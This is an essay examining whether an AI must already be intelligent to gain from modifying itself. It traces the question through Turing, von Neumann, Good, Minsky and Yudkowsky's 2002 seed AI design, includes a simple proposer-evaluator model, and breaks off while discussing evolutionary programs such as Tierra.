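# Whether an AI must already be intelligent before it can gain from modifying itself

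## What it means for an AI to improve itself, and what the question is

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself from a limited starting state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American AI theorist who coined the term, argued in 2002 that such a design helps only once the system has some intelligence to use. If he was right, self-modification cannot replace the work of building intelligence. But Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have often seen self-improving programs as the easier way to create AI. The dispute is over how much ability, and what kind, a system needs before it can benefit from changing itself.

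### What a program can change

A program is a list of instructions stored in a file, so it can change its own code by opening that file, editing the instructions and running the new version. Many programs also keep some of their know-how as rules, stored as data that the code looks up. A game-playing program, for example, might have rules of thumb about which moves to consider first. Such a program can add or delete rules without changing its code. Learned parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that are set by training, and a system usually changes them by training further. Systems built on a language model also have a scaffold, which is the ordinary program around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. A system can rewrite its whole scaffold without changing the model.

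Turing (1950), the British mathematician, asked how a machine's rules can change if they should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules never change. Learning changes lesser rules that hold only temporarily, an arrangement he compared to the Constitution of the United States. Every self-modifying program therefore has some layer that stays fixed, and where that layer sits limits how much of itself the program can change.

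A program can change itself without improving. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to evade detection software but otherwise do exactly what they did before. Yampolskiy calls this self-modification and distinguishes it from self-improvement, in which a program gets better at something. In recursive self-improvement, the system must also get better at improving itself. He gives the example of an optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code, which does not meet this requirement. He guesses that the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, with the gain falling to zero after a few more passes. The gains stop because the new optimiser runs faster but contains no optimisation that the old one lacked. Yampolskiy also excludes extra memory and faster processors, because a system that buys more hardware has not become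 better at improving itself.

A benefit from self-modification is a measured gain over what the unmodified system would have achieved with the same time and other resources. Suppose that a program solves 40 problems an hour, spends two hours rewriting itself, and then solves 45 an hour. Three hours after it started the rewriting, it has solved 45 problems, while the old version would have solved 120. The rewriting becomes a benefit only if the new version is used for more than 16 hours, because at five extra problems an hour it takes that long to make up the 80 problems it didn't solve during the rewriting. Yampolskiy points out that the gain is harder to measure for a general-purpose system, because an improvement in one area may come with a decline in another.

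### Proposer, evaluator and search budget

A self-improving system needs a proposer, which suggests changes, and an evaluator, which decides which changes to keep. The evaluator may be a test, a score, a proof or a judge. The search budget, the number of proposals the system can generate and check, limits both.

Turing described much the same arrangement in his plan for a "child machine". He estimated that sixty people writing programs at his own pace, about a thousand digits a day, might produce an adult mind in fifty years, and he wanted a faster method. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little mechanism, and then educating it. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with changes to the machine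 corresponding to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

Turing expected the process to be faster than evolution, for reasons that bear directly on Yudkowsky's claim. An intelligent experimenter can measure the advantages of a design more quickly than natural selection does. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can also probably think of a change that will fix it, instead of relying on random mutations. In Turing's plan, a person outside the machine supplies the intelligence needed to propose changes and judge them, whereas a seed AI would have to supply at least part of that intelligence itself.

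Sometimes a proposer needs hardly any intelligence. Turing gives the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 qualifies. A program that counts up from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try, and one that guesses at random needs about 150 tries on average. Blind search succeeds here because there are few candidates and the test never errs. A program has far more possible edits, and most random ones do damage. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture on machines that build other machines, von Neumann observed that arbitrary changes to a self-reproducing machine are usually lethal, but that a change confined to the instructions for a by-product leaves the machine able to reproduce.

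A small model, invented here purely as an illustration, makes the relation between proposer and evaluator exact. Let each proposal help with probability *p* and otherwise do harm, and let the help and the harm be the same size, *g*. The evaluator passes every good change and also, by mistake, a fraction *f* of the bad ones. A proposal then adds *g* with probability *p* and subtracts *g* with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, so the expected change per proposal is

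*g*(*p* − (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Chance that a proposal helps (*p*) | Share of bad changes passed (*f*) | Expected change per proposal | Kept in 1,000 proposals, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about +0.091*g* | 100 good, 9 bad |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | about −0.009*g* | 1 good, 10 bad |
| 0.001 | 0 | +0.001*g* | 1 good, 0 bad |

A system with a poor proposer can thus improve slowly if its evaluator is perfect, but it gets worse if the evaluator lets through one bad change in every 100. The break-even point is *f* = *p*/(1 − *p*). If the proposer is right one time in ten, the evaluator can let through at most 11% of the bad changes before the system gets worse. If it is right one time in a thousand, the limit is about 0.1%. These limits fall tenfold if a bad change does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, and von Neumann's lethal mutations are far more harmful than that.

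Even in the last row of the table, the system may not benefit from modifying itself. It generates and checks a thousand proposals for each gain, and the unmodified system could have used the same resources for its ordinary work.

In this model, gains compound only if they raise *p* or lower *f*. Otherwise the next thousand proposals bring the same expected change as the last thousand. If each proposal used fewer resources, the system could try more of them, but this would enlarge an expected loss as well as an expected gain. With the perfect evaluator and the poor proposer, the system needs an average of 50,000 proposals to collect 50 gains if *p* stays at 0.001. If each gain raises *p* by a tenth of its current value, it needs about 10,900. If each gain instead uses up an easy opportunity, so that the next takes a tenth more proposals to find, it needs nearly 1.2 million. Yampolskiy expects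 this last pattern from ordinary self-improvement, where the "low-hanging fruit" goes first.

Turing illustrated compounding with an atomic pile. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that each idea they receive produces, on average, less than one new idea. If each idea produces 0.9 new ones, a single idea leads to a total of ten, including itself, before the process stops. In a "supercritical" mind, where each idea produces more than one on average, the process may never stop. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

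### Three claims that people run together

The statement that an AI must already be intelligent before it can gain from modifying itself can mean at least three things.

The mildest version of the claim is that a system needs some ability before it can benefit from modifying itself. In the model, *p* must exceed (1 − *p*)*f* by enough to justify the search. The ability may be very narrow, and a program good only at speeding up sorting routines could have enough of it. A system that started from random code and still benefited would count against this version, but one would have to examine its evaluator closely, because designers who write an exact test put some of their own ability into the system.

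A stronger version is that gains compound only in a system with general intelligence. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, at any level of skill. The argument is that improving an AI takes programming, experiment and diagnosis, and a program that gets better at chess does not get better at any of these. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports an argument that also supports this version. Every learning system has a bias towards certain kinds of answer, and a stronger bias makes the system learn faster but narrows the range of what it can learn. A proposer with a strong bias might have a high *p* for one kind of change and then run out of changes of that kind. A narrow system whose gains kept producing further gains would be evidence against this version.

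The most demanding version says that a system must match the ability of the people who built it before it can improve on their work. This level of ability is separate from generality, since a young child is general but not very skilled, while a chess program can beat every human but only at chess. If this version is true, self-improvement can't help AI reach human level and can only take it further from there. Yampolskiy mentions critics who require more than human capability, and calls the result a kind of "Catch 22".

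Hall treats the question of level most carefully. Writing about what sceptics call the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a machine could learn to improve itself indefinitely, he asks whether there is a level of capability above which a program can do this. Whether humans reach that level is a separate question, because people might be able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves without either they or the machine being able to improve forever. He also distinguishes capability from speed. A chimpanzee will never create a chimp-level AI however long it works, and Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would keep improving itself.

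He himself concludes that the average individual may fall just below the level and that the scientific community as a whole is above it, so a machine of human-level intelligence could reach it by emulating the community. He argues by analogy, from animals and the history of science, and his conclusion concerns improvement without limit, which is far more than gains that compound for a while. He leaves open what a system well below human level could gain.

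To tell which of the three claims a real system bears on, we need to know what ability it started with, what it could change, who judged the changes, and whether the gains led to further gains.

### Early thresholds

The idea of a threshold is much older than the term "seed AI", but early writers placed the threshold at different points and did not all measure the same quantity.

Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a set of lectures published posthumously in 1966, discusses "complication", his term for how difficult and involved an object's tasks can be. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last, yet living things do not get simpler with each generation. To show how machines could also avoid this decline, von Neumann combined a unit that builds whatever a description specifies,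 a unit that copies descriptions, and a controller that runs the two in turn and attaches the copied description to the finished product. Given a description of itself, the combined machine builds another like it, description included. If the description also covers a further machine, it builds that as well.

He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while above that size the process "can become explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of simple parts, but conceded that he had no good estimate and no way yet to measure complication. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, formally proves that such a threshold exists, under its own definition of a system's rank.

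Von Neumann's critical size is less similar to the thresholds proposed by writers on AI than it seems, though they often cite it as a forerunner. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection, which is different from intelligence. In his construction, the new design comes from a mutation or from whoever writes the machine's description. The machine passes changes on but has no means of finding good ones.

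The British statistician Irving John Good put the threshold in terms of intelligence. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), he suggested that a machine would probably pass from inferior to superior to a man once it "could do its own programming". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a machine "good enough" could be put to work on designing a better one and that an "explosion" would follow, but he did not specify how good the first machine had to be.

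The best-known version of the argument comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones, in an "intelligence explosion".

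Good's argument treats superhuman ability as sufficient for self-improvement, though people sometimes mistake it for evidence that such ability is necessary. Good starts from a machine far more intelligent than any human and leaves open what a lesser machine could do. The intelligence explosion also depends on a premise about compounding. Yampolskiy notes that when the philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument as a mathematical induction, he had to assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. The optimiser that speeds itself up and then stalls shows that a gain in performance need not increase that capacity.

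Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a weaker requirement in September 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement. The proposer needs that understanding, and the evaluator needs to recognise improvements. He did not mention human-level ability in either condition. Minsky had also co-written the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which put intelligence before self-improvement. Hall quotes its statement that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably carry out activities best described as self-improvement.

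Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". In lines that Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky called this a threshold and said it was hard to know how close it was. He thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" because they could deal only with improving programs much simpler than themselves.

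## Yudkowsky's seed AI design of 2002

Minsky asked only that a self-improving program have a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving. Yudkowsky (2002) asked for much more. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper, mostly describes the kind of mind that programmers would have to build before self-improvement could work. He released it as a draft in April 2002, and the AI researchers Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) published it as a chapter of their collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. Its forerunner was *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a plan whose steps Yudkowsky listed in a mailing-list post, *Milestones for GISAI* (2001).

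Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that seed AI does not avoid the challenge of general intelligence "by bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". It begins to bring benefits only once there is "some degree of available intelligence to be utilized". True recursive self-improvement comes later, when the AI has general intelligence and significant "holonic understanding". "Holonic" describes anything that is both a whole made of parts and a part of a larger whole. For instance, a programmer with a holonic understanding of a chess program can trace how one line of its code affects the move it makes.

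On Yudkowsky's account, a weak AI can benefit from modifying itself, but its gains will not compound until it is generally intelligent and understands how its code makes it so. He did not think it must first match its builders. His example was the optimising compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. A skilled person may still produce faster code than a compiler over a short stretch, but people leave most of this work to compilers because it is tedious and compilers do not get bored.

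Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to be a small part of the work. In *Re: AI:This is how we do it* (2002), a post from two months before the paper's release, he guessed that 80% of the effort would go into building general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving, and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for safe and benevolent. Later definitions of seed AI often have a different emphasis. LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that would probably begin with "a minimal intelligence" and reach human level or beyond by rewriting itself many times without human intervention. In the 2002 account, human programmers make nearly all the early improvements.

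### Why he rejected a single principle of intelligence

If intelligence came from one simple principle, a programmer could put that principle into a short program and let the program rewrite itself. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers had spent fifty years looking for such a principle, a habit he called "physics envy". Physicists do find short equations behind many complicated phenomena. Researchers who expected the same of the mind seized on one feature at a time, such as logical deduction or the parallel working of neurons, and hoped that everything else would follow from it.

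Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a body. A heart supplies oxygen to the other organs, and a person dies without one, even though it does not help anyone run down prey in the way that strong legs do. In the same way, he argued, a mind is a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another and work only together. He believed this because natural selection keeps whatever helps at the time and has no tendency to produce designs with simple, general principles of operation.

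Yudkowsky wrote that complexity alone would achieve nothing, since a mind needs the right parts doing the right things. He accepted that some simple methods are widely useful, and described neural networks and simulated evolution as "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent. Given enough computing power, one can train them on any problem where small changes lead gradually towards a solution. He thought they were tools that might support the early stages of a mind but could not be the whole of one.

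Yudkowsky thought the most harmful mistake in AI had been to imitate a high-level ability without the lower levels that produce it. He gave the example of researchers who don't know how a computer adds two 32-bit numbers and try to write down every sum as a separate fact, which would take about 18 billion billion entries. A computer uses a rule for adding two binary digits and a carried digit, which has only eight cases, and applies it 32 times. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair, because it could not prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason, but he suspected that AI's notorious difficulty with common sense came largely from listing results that a mind generates through lower-level processes.

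### The five levels

The top level of Yudkowsky's design is deliberation, the train of thought that people notice when they talk a problem through in their heads. Explaining, planning and designing happen at this level, so an AI would also think about how to redesign itself here. Four lower levels support deliberation.

The lowest level is code and the data structures it works on. In a brain, neurons play this role. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to limit what they wrote at this level. A programmer usually works out how to solve a problem and writes the method down, which produces a program that solves only that problem. An AI needs whatever ability the programmer used to find the method, and people can't see that ability by introspection. He thought the most important skill for an AI developer was knowing what not to program.

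The level above the code consists of sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing. A modality processes the input from a sensor, such as a camera or microphone, through a series of layers, each using the results of the one before. In human sight, early layers pick out contrasts and edges, and later ones deal with motion and whole objects. A modality starts with this machinery but no facts about the world. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution gave people circuits for edges and shading and left them to learn about butterflies. He also thought that the layers must be able to run in reverse, so that a mind can build an image as well as analyse one. For a first AI, he advised builders to use a simple simulated world and senses made for it, rather than copy human sight.

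The next level is concepts, which a mind abstracts from its experiences and stores for reuse. A concept must let the mind both recognise a quality in an image and impose that quality on one. For example, a person who has seen many red things can recognise another one, and can also imagine red grass.

In Yudkowsky's account, thoughts combine concepts into structures that a mind uses once and then discards. He asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges, and he reconstructed the steps his mind must have gone through in under a second. It took the shape of a triangle and ignored any colour. It noticed that a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so it settled on a pyramid. Then it rounded the edges, because sharp glass is dangerous. He offered this as an illustration, not as evidence, but it shows how much processing he thought a short phrase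 could trigger.

In the 2001 post, concepts depend on the modality beneath them. For example, an AI can apply the concept "three billiard balls" by pairing each ball in a remembered image of three with one ball in the scene in front of it. If no ball is left over on either side, the concept applies. The AI can do this only if its modality has already separated the scene into individual balls. The post also describes a test of whether the AI can form such a concept for itself. The programmers write the concept by hand, check that it works, and delete it. They then put the AI in a simulated world where the concept would be useful and see whether it forms again. Yudkowsky expected the more abstract concept "number" to be extremely difficult.

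Many AI programs of the time had no modality and stored concepts as labels linked to other labels. Yudkowsky pointed out that if somebody renamed all the labels at random, nobody could tell from the program whether "G0025" had once meant a hamburger or a chair.

This arrangement of levels affects which parts of itself an AI can change. If programmers write a concept by hand, the AI may be unable to alter it, because the AI's own processes did not make it and may not be able to take it apart. Yudkowsky called this problem "opacity". He called a second problem "isolation". An AI that receives a finished piece of knowledge has missed the simpler things it would have learned on the way, so it lacks the associations that make the knowledge useful. His remedy was to let the AI form its own content wherever possible, since processes good enough to create a concept can probably improve it too.

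### A complete but very weak mind

Human intelligence evolved in the opposite order to the one Yudkowsky proposed for AI. Natural selection has no foresight, so each new part of an animal has to be useful with the parts already there. In his simplified example, an eye needs five genes, and each gene occurs independently in a fifth of the population, so only one individual in 3,125 would have a whole eye. Selection therefore has to spread the parts one after another, each for some advantage of its own. The ancestors of humans had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence, which appeared only when most of what it needed had already evolved for other purposes.

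A human designer can plan ahead and install parts that are useless until they are all in place. Yudkowsky therefore thought that a successful project would start with a crude version of every necessary part, already connected into a supersystem. This "complete but imbecilic mind" would then develop from primitive to complex general intelligence. He expected even the crudest complete mind to need a tremendous amount of machinery, so "primitive" did not mean simple. AERA, which a later section examines, is an attempt to design a small system of this kind.

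Starting this way lets the system use any intelligence it has, however slight, to build the rest. The paper's best argument for this concerns changes that have to happen together. In the genetic code, 64 three-letter "words" of DNA stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several words mean the same thing. An organism could make a wider range of proteins if one of the spare words stood for a new amino acid. But changing its meaning would corrupt every gene that already uses the word, unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Evolution can't coordinate changes like this, but human engineers do it routinely.

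The model of proposer and evaluator from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a program allows 1,000 possible edits, and one pair of them would help although either edit alone does harm. A proposer that tries edits one at a time will never get the pair accepted, because a good evaluator rejects each half. If it tries pairs at random, it has 499,500 to choose from, so *p*, the chance that a proposal helps, is about 0.000002. A designer who understands why the two edits belong together can propose them immediately, which makes *p* much higher. In these terms, Yudkowsky claims that a self-modifying program without intelligence has no way to raise *p*.

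### The chicken-and-egg limit

Yudkowsky admitted that his plan has "a chicken-and-egg limit" because it relies on the AI's intelligence to help build the AI, but that intelligence does not exist until most of the building is done. Until the whole system works, the programmers can draw only on whatever unthinking competence its separate parts have. Even then, the AI will be very weak at first, and the weaker it is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand.

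Yudkowsky concluded that a young AI would have to concentrate on small parts of itself, using simple measures of performance that the programmers supply. A plausible example is a routine that searches the AI's memory. A weak AI might be able to follow how the routine works and try a faster version, with a timer to check whether it succeeded. It could not judge whether it would think better if it remembered different things, since that depends on how memory serves all the other parts. The programmers therefore act as the evaluator, or at least choose it, and they also choose the problem. Yudkowsky thought that even this much help from the AI was worth having, because a computer can work through small adjustments quickly and without the boredom that people feel.

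This limit allows a program to modify itself before it is intelligent, and the 2001 plan included such modification. Its first stage combines "the reach for general intelligence" with "unintelligent self-modification", in which rules that improve other rules run in the background, as in EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s. In the second stage the AI uses its general intelligence to redesign itself, and in the third it brings its skills, especially in design, up to human level. Unintelligent self-modification is useful in this plan, but the programmers' work on symbols and thoughts gets the AI to the second stage.

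The 2001 post is also more cautious than the later paper about what the steps prove. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a "hard takeoff", but he did not know whether they were necessary. A hard takeoff is self-improvement that continues without significant further human input until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. He assumed for planning purposes that human-style intelligence would take a great deal of work, but for safety purposes that a takeoff might conceivably begin in the first stage, before general intelligence.

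### Stages of self-improvement

The 2002 paper divides the AI's progress further, using separate scales for how well it understands code, how far its improvements lead to further improvements, and how it and the programmers divide the work. Yudkowsky called the steps on these scales "epochs". An AI need not reach the same step on every scale at the same time.

| Step | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Division of work |
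|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites code but leaves the method unchanged | Applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more | The AI adds no more than an ordinary compiler would |
| 2 | Replaces one method with another that serves the same simple purpose | Finds further gains by search, at a steeply rising cost | The AI improves a few components without noticeably speeding up the project |
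| 3 | Connects simple measures of usefulness with particular methods, and can invent new ones | Always has many small improvements in view, but only the programmers can open up new kinds | The AI does a significant share of the work, while the programmers' creativity drives progress |
| 4 | Connects the idea of intelligence with its own thinking and its own code | Sometimes becomes smart enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

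An optimising compiler is at the first step of every scale. To reach the second step in understanding code, the AI must understand what a piece of code is for. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed. A programmer can build one in several ways, and an AI at this step would see what they have in common and could swap one for another. He said no AI in 2002 could work this out for itself.

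On the second scale, an AI at step 2 needs exponentially more computing power to make a linear series of gains. If each gain takes twice as much computing power as the one before, ten gains take 1,023 times as much as the first, and twenty take more than a million times as much. At step 3 the AI rarely runs out of things to try, but the improvements are minor, and it depends on the programmers to make it clever enough to see better ones. Its own gains do not have this effect until step 4. Recursive self-improvement, in the sense used here, begins at that step, and Yudkowsky put general intelligence before it.

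Yudkowsky warned repeatedly that being able to invent a new method does not mean the method is any good. An AI at step 4 on the first scale might propose new ways of thinking that are all worse than the ones it has. But he thought that a supposed AI without significant intelligence to begin with would stay at the first step of understanding code forever.

Yudkowsky deliberately ended the lists before the point where the AI equals its programmers, because AI researchers of the time disliked discussing anything beyond it. Past that point, he was interested in whether reaching one level of ability reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next. Turing's analogy of the atomic pile raises the same problem, and neither Turing nor Yudkowsky knew the critical size. But Yudkowsky thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if an AI stopped improving at exactly the human level, since humans were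 just the first species clever enough to ask about it.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky thought human history, where knowledge has built on knowledge at an increasing pace, was a misleading comparison, though people who expect rapid self-improvement often use it. To explain why, he divided self-improvement into two kinds. In weak self-improvement, an outside process of roughly constant ability works on a store of content, and the items in the store help one another. In strong self-improvement, changes to the content also make the improving process more intelligent.

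Yudkowsky gives human evolution and human culture as examples of weak self-improvement. In human evolution, adaptations for intelligence and language opened the way to other adaptations, but mutation and selection worked just as they had before. In human culture, each discovery makes further discoveries easier, but the brains that make them have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years. A seed AI would be an example of strong self-improvement, because it would use its intelligence to improve the parts that produce it.

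Yudkowsky argued that both historical processes had a powerful improver from the start, whereas a seed AI begins with a very weak one. One therefore cannot infer from the growth of culture that an AI's early progress will be at least exponential, or that its later progress will be at most exponential. If an AI becomes slightly more intelligent by improving a few of its own components, it may then be able to improve them again. But if those components are only a small part of the whole, the second gain will be small and may not lead to a third. He wrote that the programmers' contribution would dominate at this stage.

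Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, challenged the distinction in 2006. He argued that the top level of an intelligent system may be very simple, like an auctioneer who knows only how to pick the highest bid, and that it can stay fixed forever while the levels below it improve. He also denied that culture merely adds content. People invented the axiomatic method and passed it on through language, and those who learned it could think better.

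Yudkowsky (2006) argued in a mailing-list reply, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, that it doesn't matter which level of an AI improves, because the AI can apply its whole intelligence to the task. He challenged Baum to speed up his neurons from 200 to 200 million cycles a second by thought alone, or to give his mind a hundred times as much brain the same way. "The further down you reach, the more power," he wrote. He called this a cheap shot, though a valid one, and added that improving the brain's built-in software would probably bring equally large gains.

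Baum's point about culture is still a good one, because writing and the scientific method did raise people's ability to find further improvements, which is what defines strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky's examples show a deeper layer that people can't yet change, but they all involve better hardware, which Yampolskiy does not count as recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's further claim about the brain's software was a guess, as he more or less said. It seems better to treat the difference between weak and strong as a matter of degree, and to ask of any real system which layer stays fixed and how much that layer contributes to finding improvements.

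### A sense for code

Yudkowsky expected an AI to have one large advantage over people early on. Humans evolved to see and hear, but they have no sense for computer code, so they have to reason about it step by step. He compared a programmer to a blind painter who puts down one dot at a time, and he thought programs break so easily because people have to write them this way. An AI's builders could give it a sensory modality for code, which would let it perceive the structure of a program much as people perceive the shape of a chair. The same modality might cover everything from a simple teaching language to the machine's own instructions.

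Yudkowsky argued that an AI with such a sense might beat human programmers while its general intelligence was still well below theirs. His argument contradicts the view that a system must match its builders before it can improve on their work, because the AI would need to surpass them only at programming.

The idea of a specialised sense for programming also raises doubts about Yudkowsky's claim that compounding gains require general intelligence. If such a sense can make a fairly primitive mind an outstanding programmer, perhaps a system with little else could improve itself. Yudkowsky assumed the system would also have some general intelligence, but the paper doesn't establish how much is needed.

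### General intelligence or skill at programming

The paper makes a strong case that a self-improving system needs skill at design, because many good changes have to be made together and a designer has to know what a part is for before replacing it with something different. The case that the system also needs general intelligence is weaker. It depends mainly on the fourth step of understanding code, where the AI has an idea of intelligence and can connect it with its own algorithms.

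A narrower system might improve its intelligence without knowing what intelligence is. Suppose an outside test measures how well each new version of a program solves many kinds of problems. A system that is good only at writing code could try changes and keep those that raise the score. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the people who wrote the test supplied the missing understanding, and that the system would still have to choose sensible changes from an enormous number. A skilled programmer who doesn't know how learning works may spend years making an AI faster and tidier without making it more intelligent. But this is a claim about how hard the search is, which depends on the test and the computing power available, and the paper has no measurement of either.

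Yudkowsky described general intelligence as the best strategy for reaching the point where improvements trigger one another. "But in theory, general cognition might not be required," he wrote, noting that evolution had managed without it. The prospect disturbed him because he could see no way to make an unthinking process respect human morality. Evolution shows that a search without intelligence can produce intelligence, given vast amounts of time. But he classified evolution as an outside process that never became cleverer as it went along, so it provides little evidence about whether gains can compound inside a system that lacks general intelligence.

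The answer also depends on how general intelligence is defined. Goertzel and Pennachin count "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" as part of what makes an AI general, along with the ability to solve many kinds of problems and learn to solve new ones. Under that definition, it is unsurprising that a system needs general intelligence to redesign itself. The definition used here leaves out self-understanding, so the claim could be false.

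### What became of the architecture

The design has not fared well as a guide to building general intelligence. Language models are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text, at first mainly to predict what comes next. The same network can then translate, answer questions about law and write programs. Its designers chose its structure and training method, but they did not write separate subsystems for concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A method of the kind Yudkowsky called generic has produced the breadth he thought required a supersystem of carefully designed parts.

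Some of what he wrote about neural networks has held up better. He recognised that they are easier to train than ordinary code, because a small change to a network usually has a small effect, while a small change to a program usually makes it crash. He also said their usefulness depends on available computing power, which has grown enormously since 2002. And he urged programmers not to build in by hand what a system could learn. The makers of language models have taken that advice much further than he did, since he still expected programmers to write the sensory modalities.

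A defender of the architecture can reply that training may produce specialised parts inside a network without anyone designing them. The supersystem would then exist, and Yudkowsky would have been wrong only about who has to build it. His comparison with the heart suggests a test. Researchers would have to disable one part of a network and see whether the network loses abilities of many kinds, as a body does without a heart, or only gets worse at one task. Finding that some parts respond to faces and others to grammar would not be enough. Even a clear result would support only his account of what general intelligence consists of, and his advice to begin with a hand-built mind would still be unnecessary.

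The failure of that advice doesn't refute his main claim about self-modification, because a system can acquire the intelligence it needs through training as well as design. Training is itself close to what he called weak self-improvement, since a fixed outside procedure improves the learned parameters. AI developers have also followed the order he recommended, with general ability first and self-improvement afterwards. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, today's leading models can already write and refine their own software. But the fact that companies took this route doesn't show that it was the only one, and evidence on that has to come from systems that began with much less ability.

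By 2006 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about part of the paper. In his reply to Baum, he still called it "a decent hypothesis" about how general intelligence evolved in humans, and he stood by the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. The paper had said that a seed AI is capable of strong self-improvement, but he now preferred to say that people could probably build some minds capable of it. He now called the growth of culture accelerating rather than exponential, and he doubted whether human evolution had accelerated at all on the way to general intelligence.

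His larger retraction concerned the word "complexity". He now thought that calling intelligence complex explains no more than calling it magical, unless one can specify the complex process. He called it "the right mistake to make at the time", because it had led him to study many subjects when he might have settled for a simple theory. But the 2002 case against a single principle relies heavily on that word. Without it, the case rests on the particular mechanisms he proposed, such as layers of perception that can run in reverse, and each of those needs its own evidence.

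## Programs that start from random code or random play

Biological evolution produced general intelligence without being intelligent, so some progress does not need intelligence at the start. Since the 1990s, researchers have set up programs that repeat small parts of what evolution did. Some began as random bytes, some began as empty files, and one began by playing the board game Go at random.

### Evolution and what it would cost to repeat

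In evolution, random mutation changes genes without regard to what an animal needs. Survival and reproduction then filter those changes, and nobody had to design that filter. Neither mutation nor selection involves any understanding, yet over hundreds of millions of years they turned simple nervous systems into human brains.

Several writers have argued that if evolution, a blind process, could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to build human-level AI before very long. Shulman and Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012). A more literal plan would be to run evolution itself on a computer. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match the computing power of the entire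 evolution of intelligence. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A century of growth at that pace would multiply computing power by 2<sup>50</sup>, or about a million billion.

A programmer might need less computation than evolution did, because evolution selected for reproduction and produced intelligence only as a side effect, while a programmer could select for intelligence directly. But the programmer might also need far more, because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. If it evolves on only one Earth-like planet in a million, the inhabitants of that planet will still see that it evolved on theirs, just as they would if it evolved on every planet. An engineer who simulated one planet's evolution would almost certainly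 fail, and would need a million simulations, on average, to succeed once.

Other clever animals provide some evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The selection effect does not directly explain octopus intelligence, because humans would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses had become intelligent. In a set of slides, Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from an ancestor resembling a flatworm, and that their intelligence seems to have evolved relatively easily. He lists three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may also be easy to evolve, or the last step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard. The flatworm-like ancestor may instead have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, without which humans would not exist.

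The selection effect changes the estimated cost of evolution, but not the fact that it produced intelligence at least once.

### Random programs that overwrite one another

Natural selection cannot begin until something copies itself. For Tierra, a system from 1991, Thomas Ray wrote a self-replicating program by hand. It ran on a simulated computer, where a colony of programs competed for processor time and memory while mutations altered them. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the colony diversified, and some of its programs became parasites or lived in symbiosis. Tierra is therefore evidence about what happens after replication begins, since the first replicator came from Ray's programming skill.

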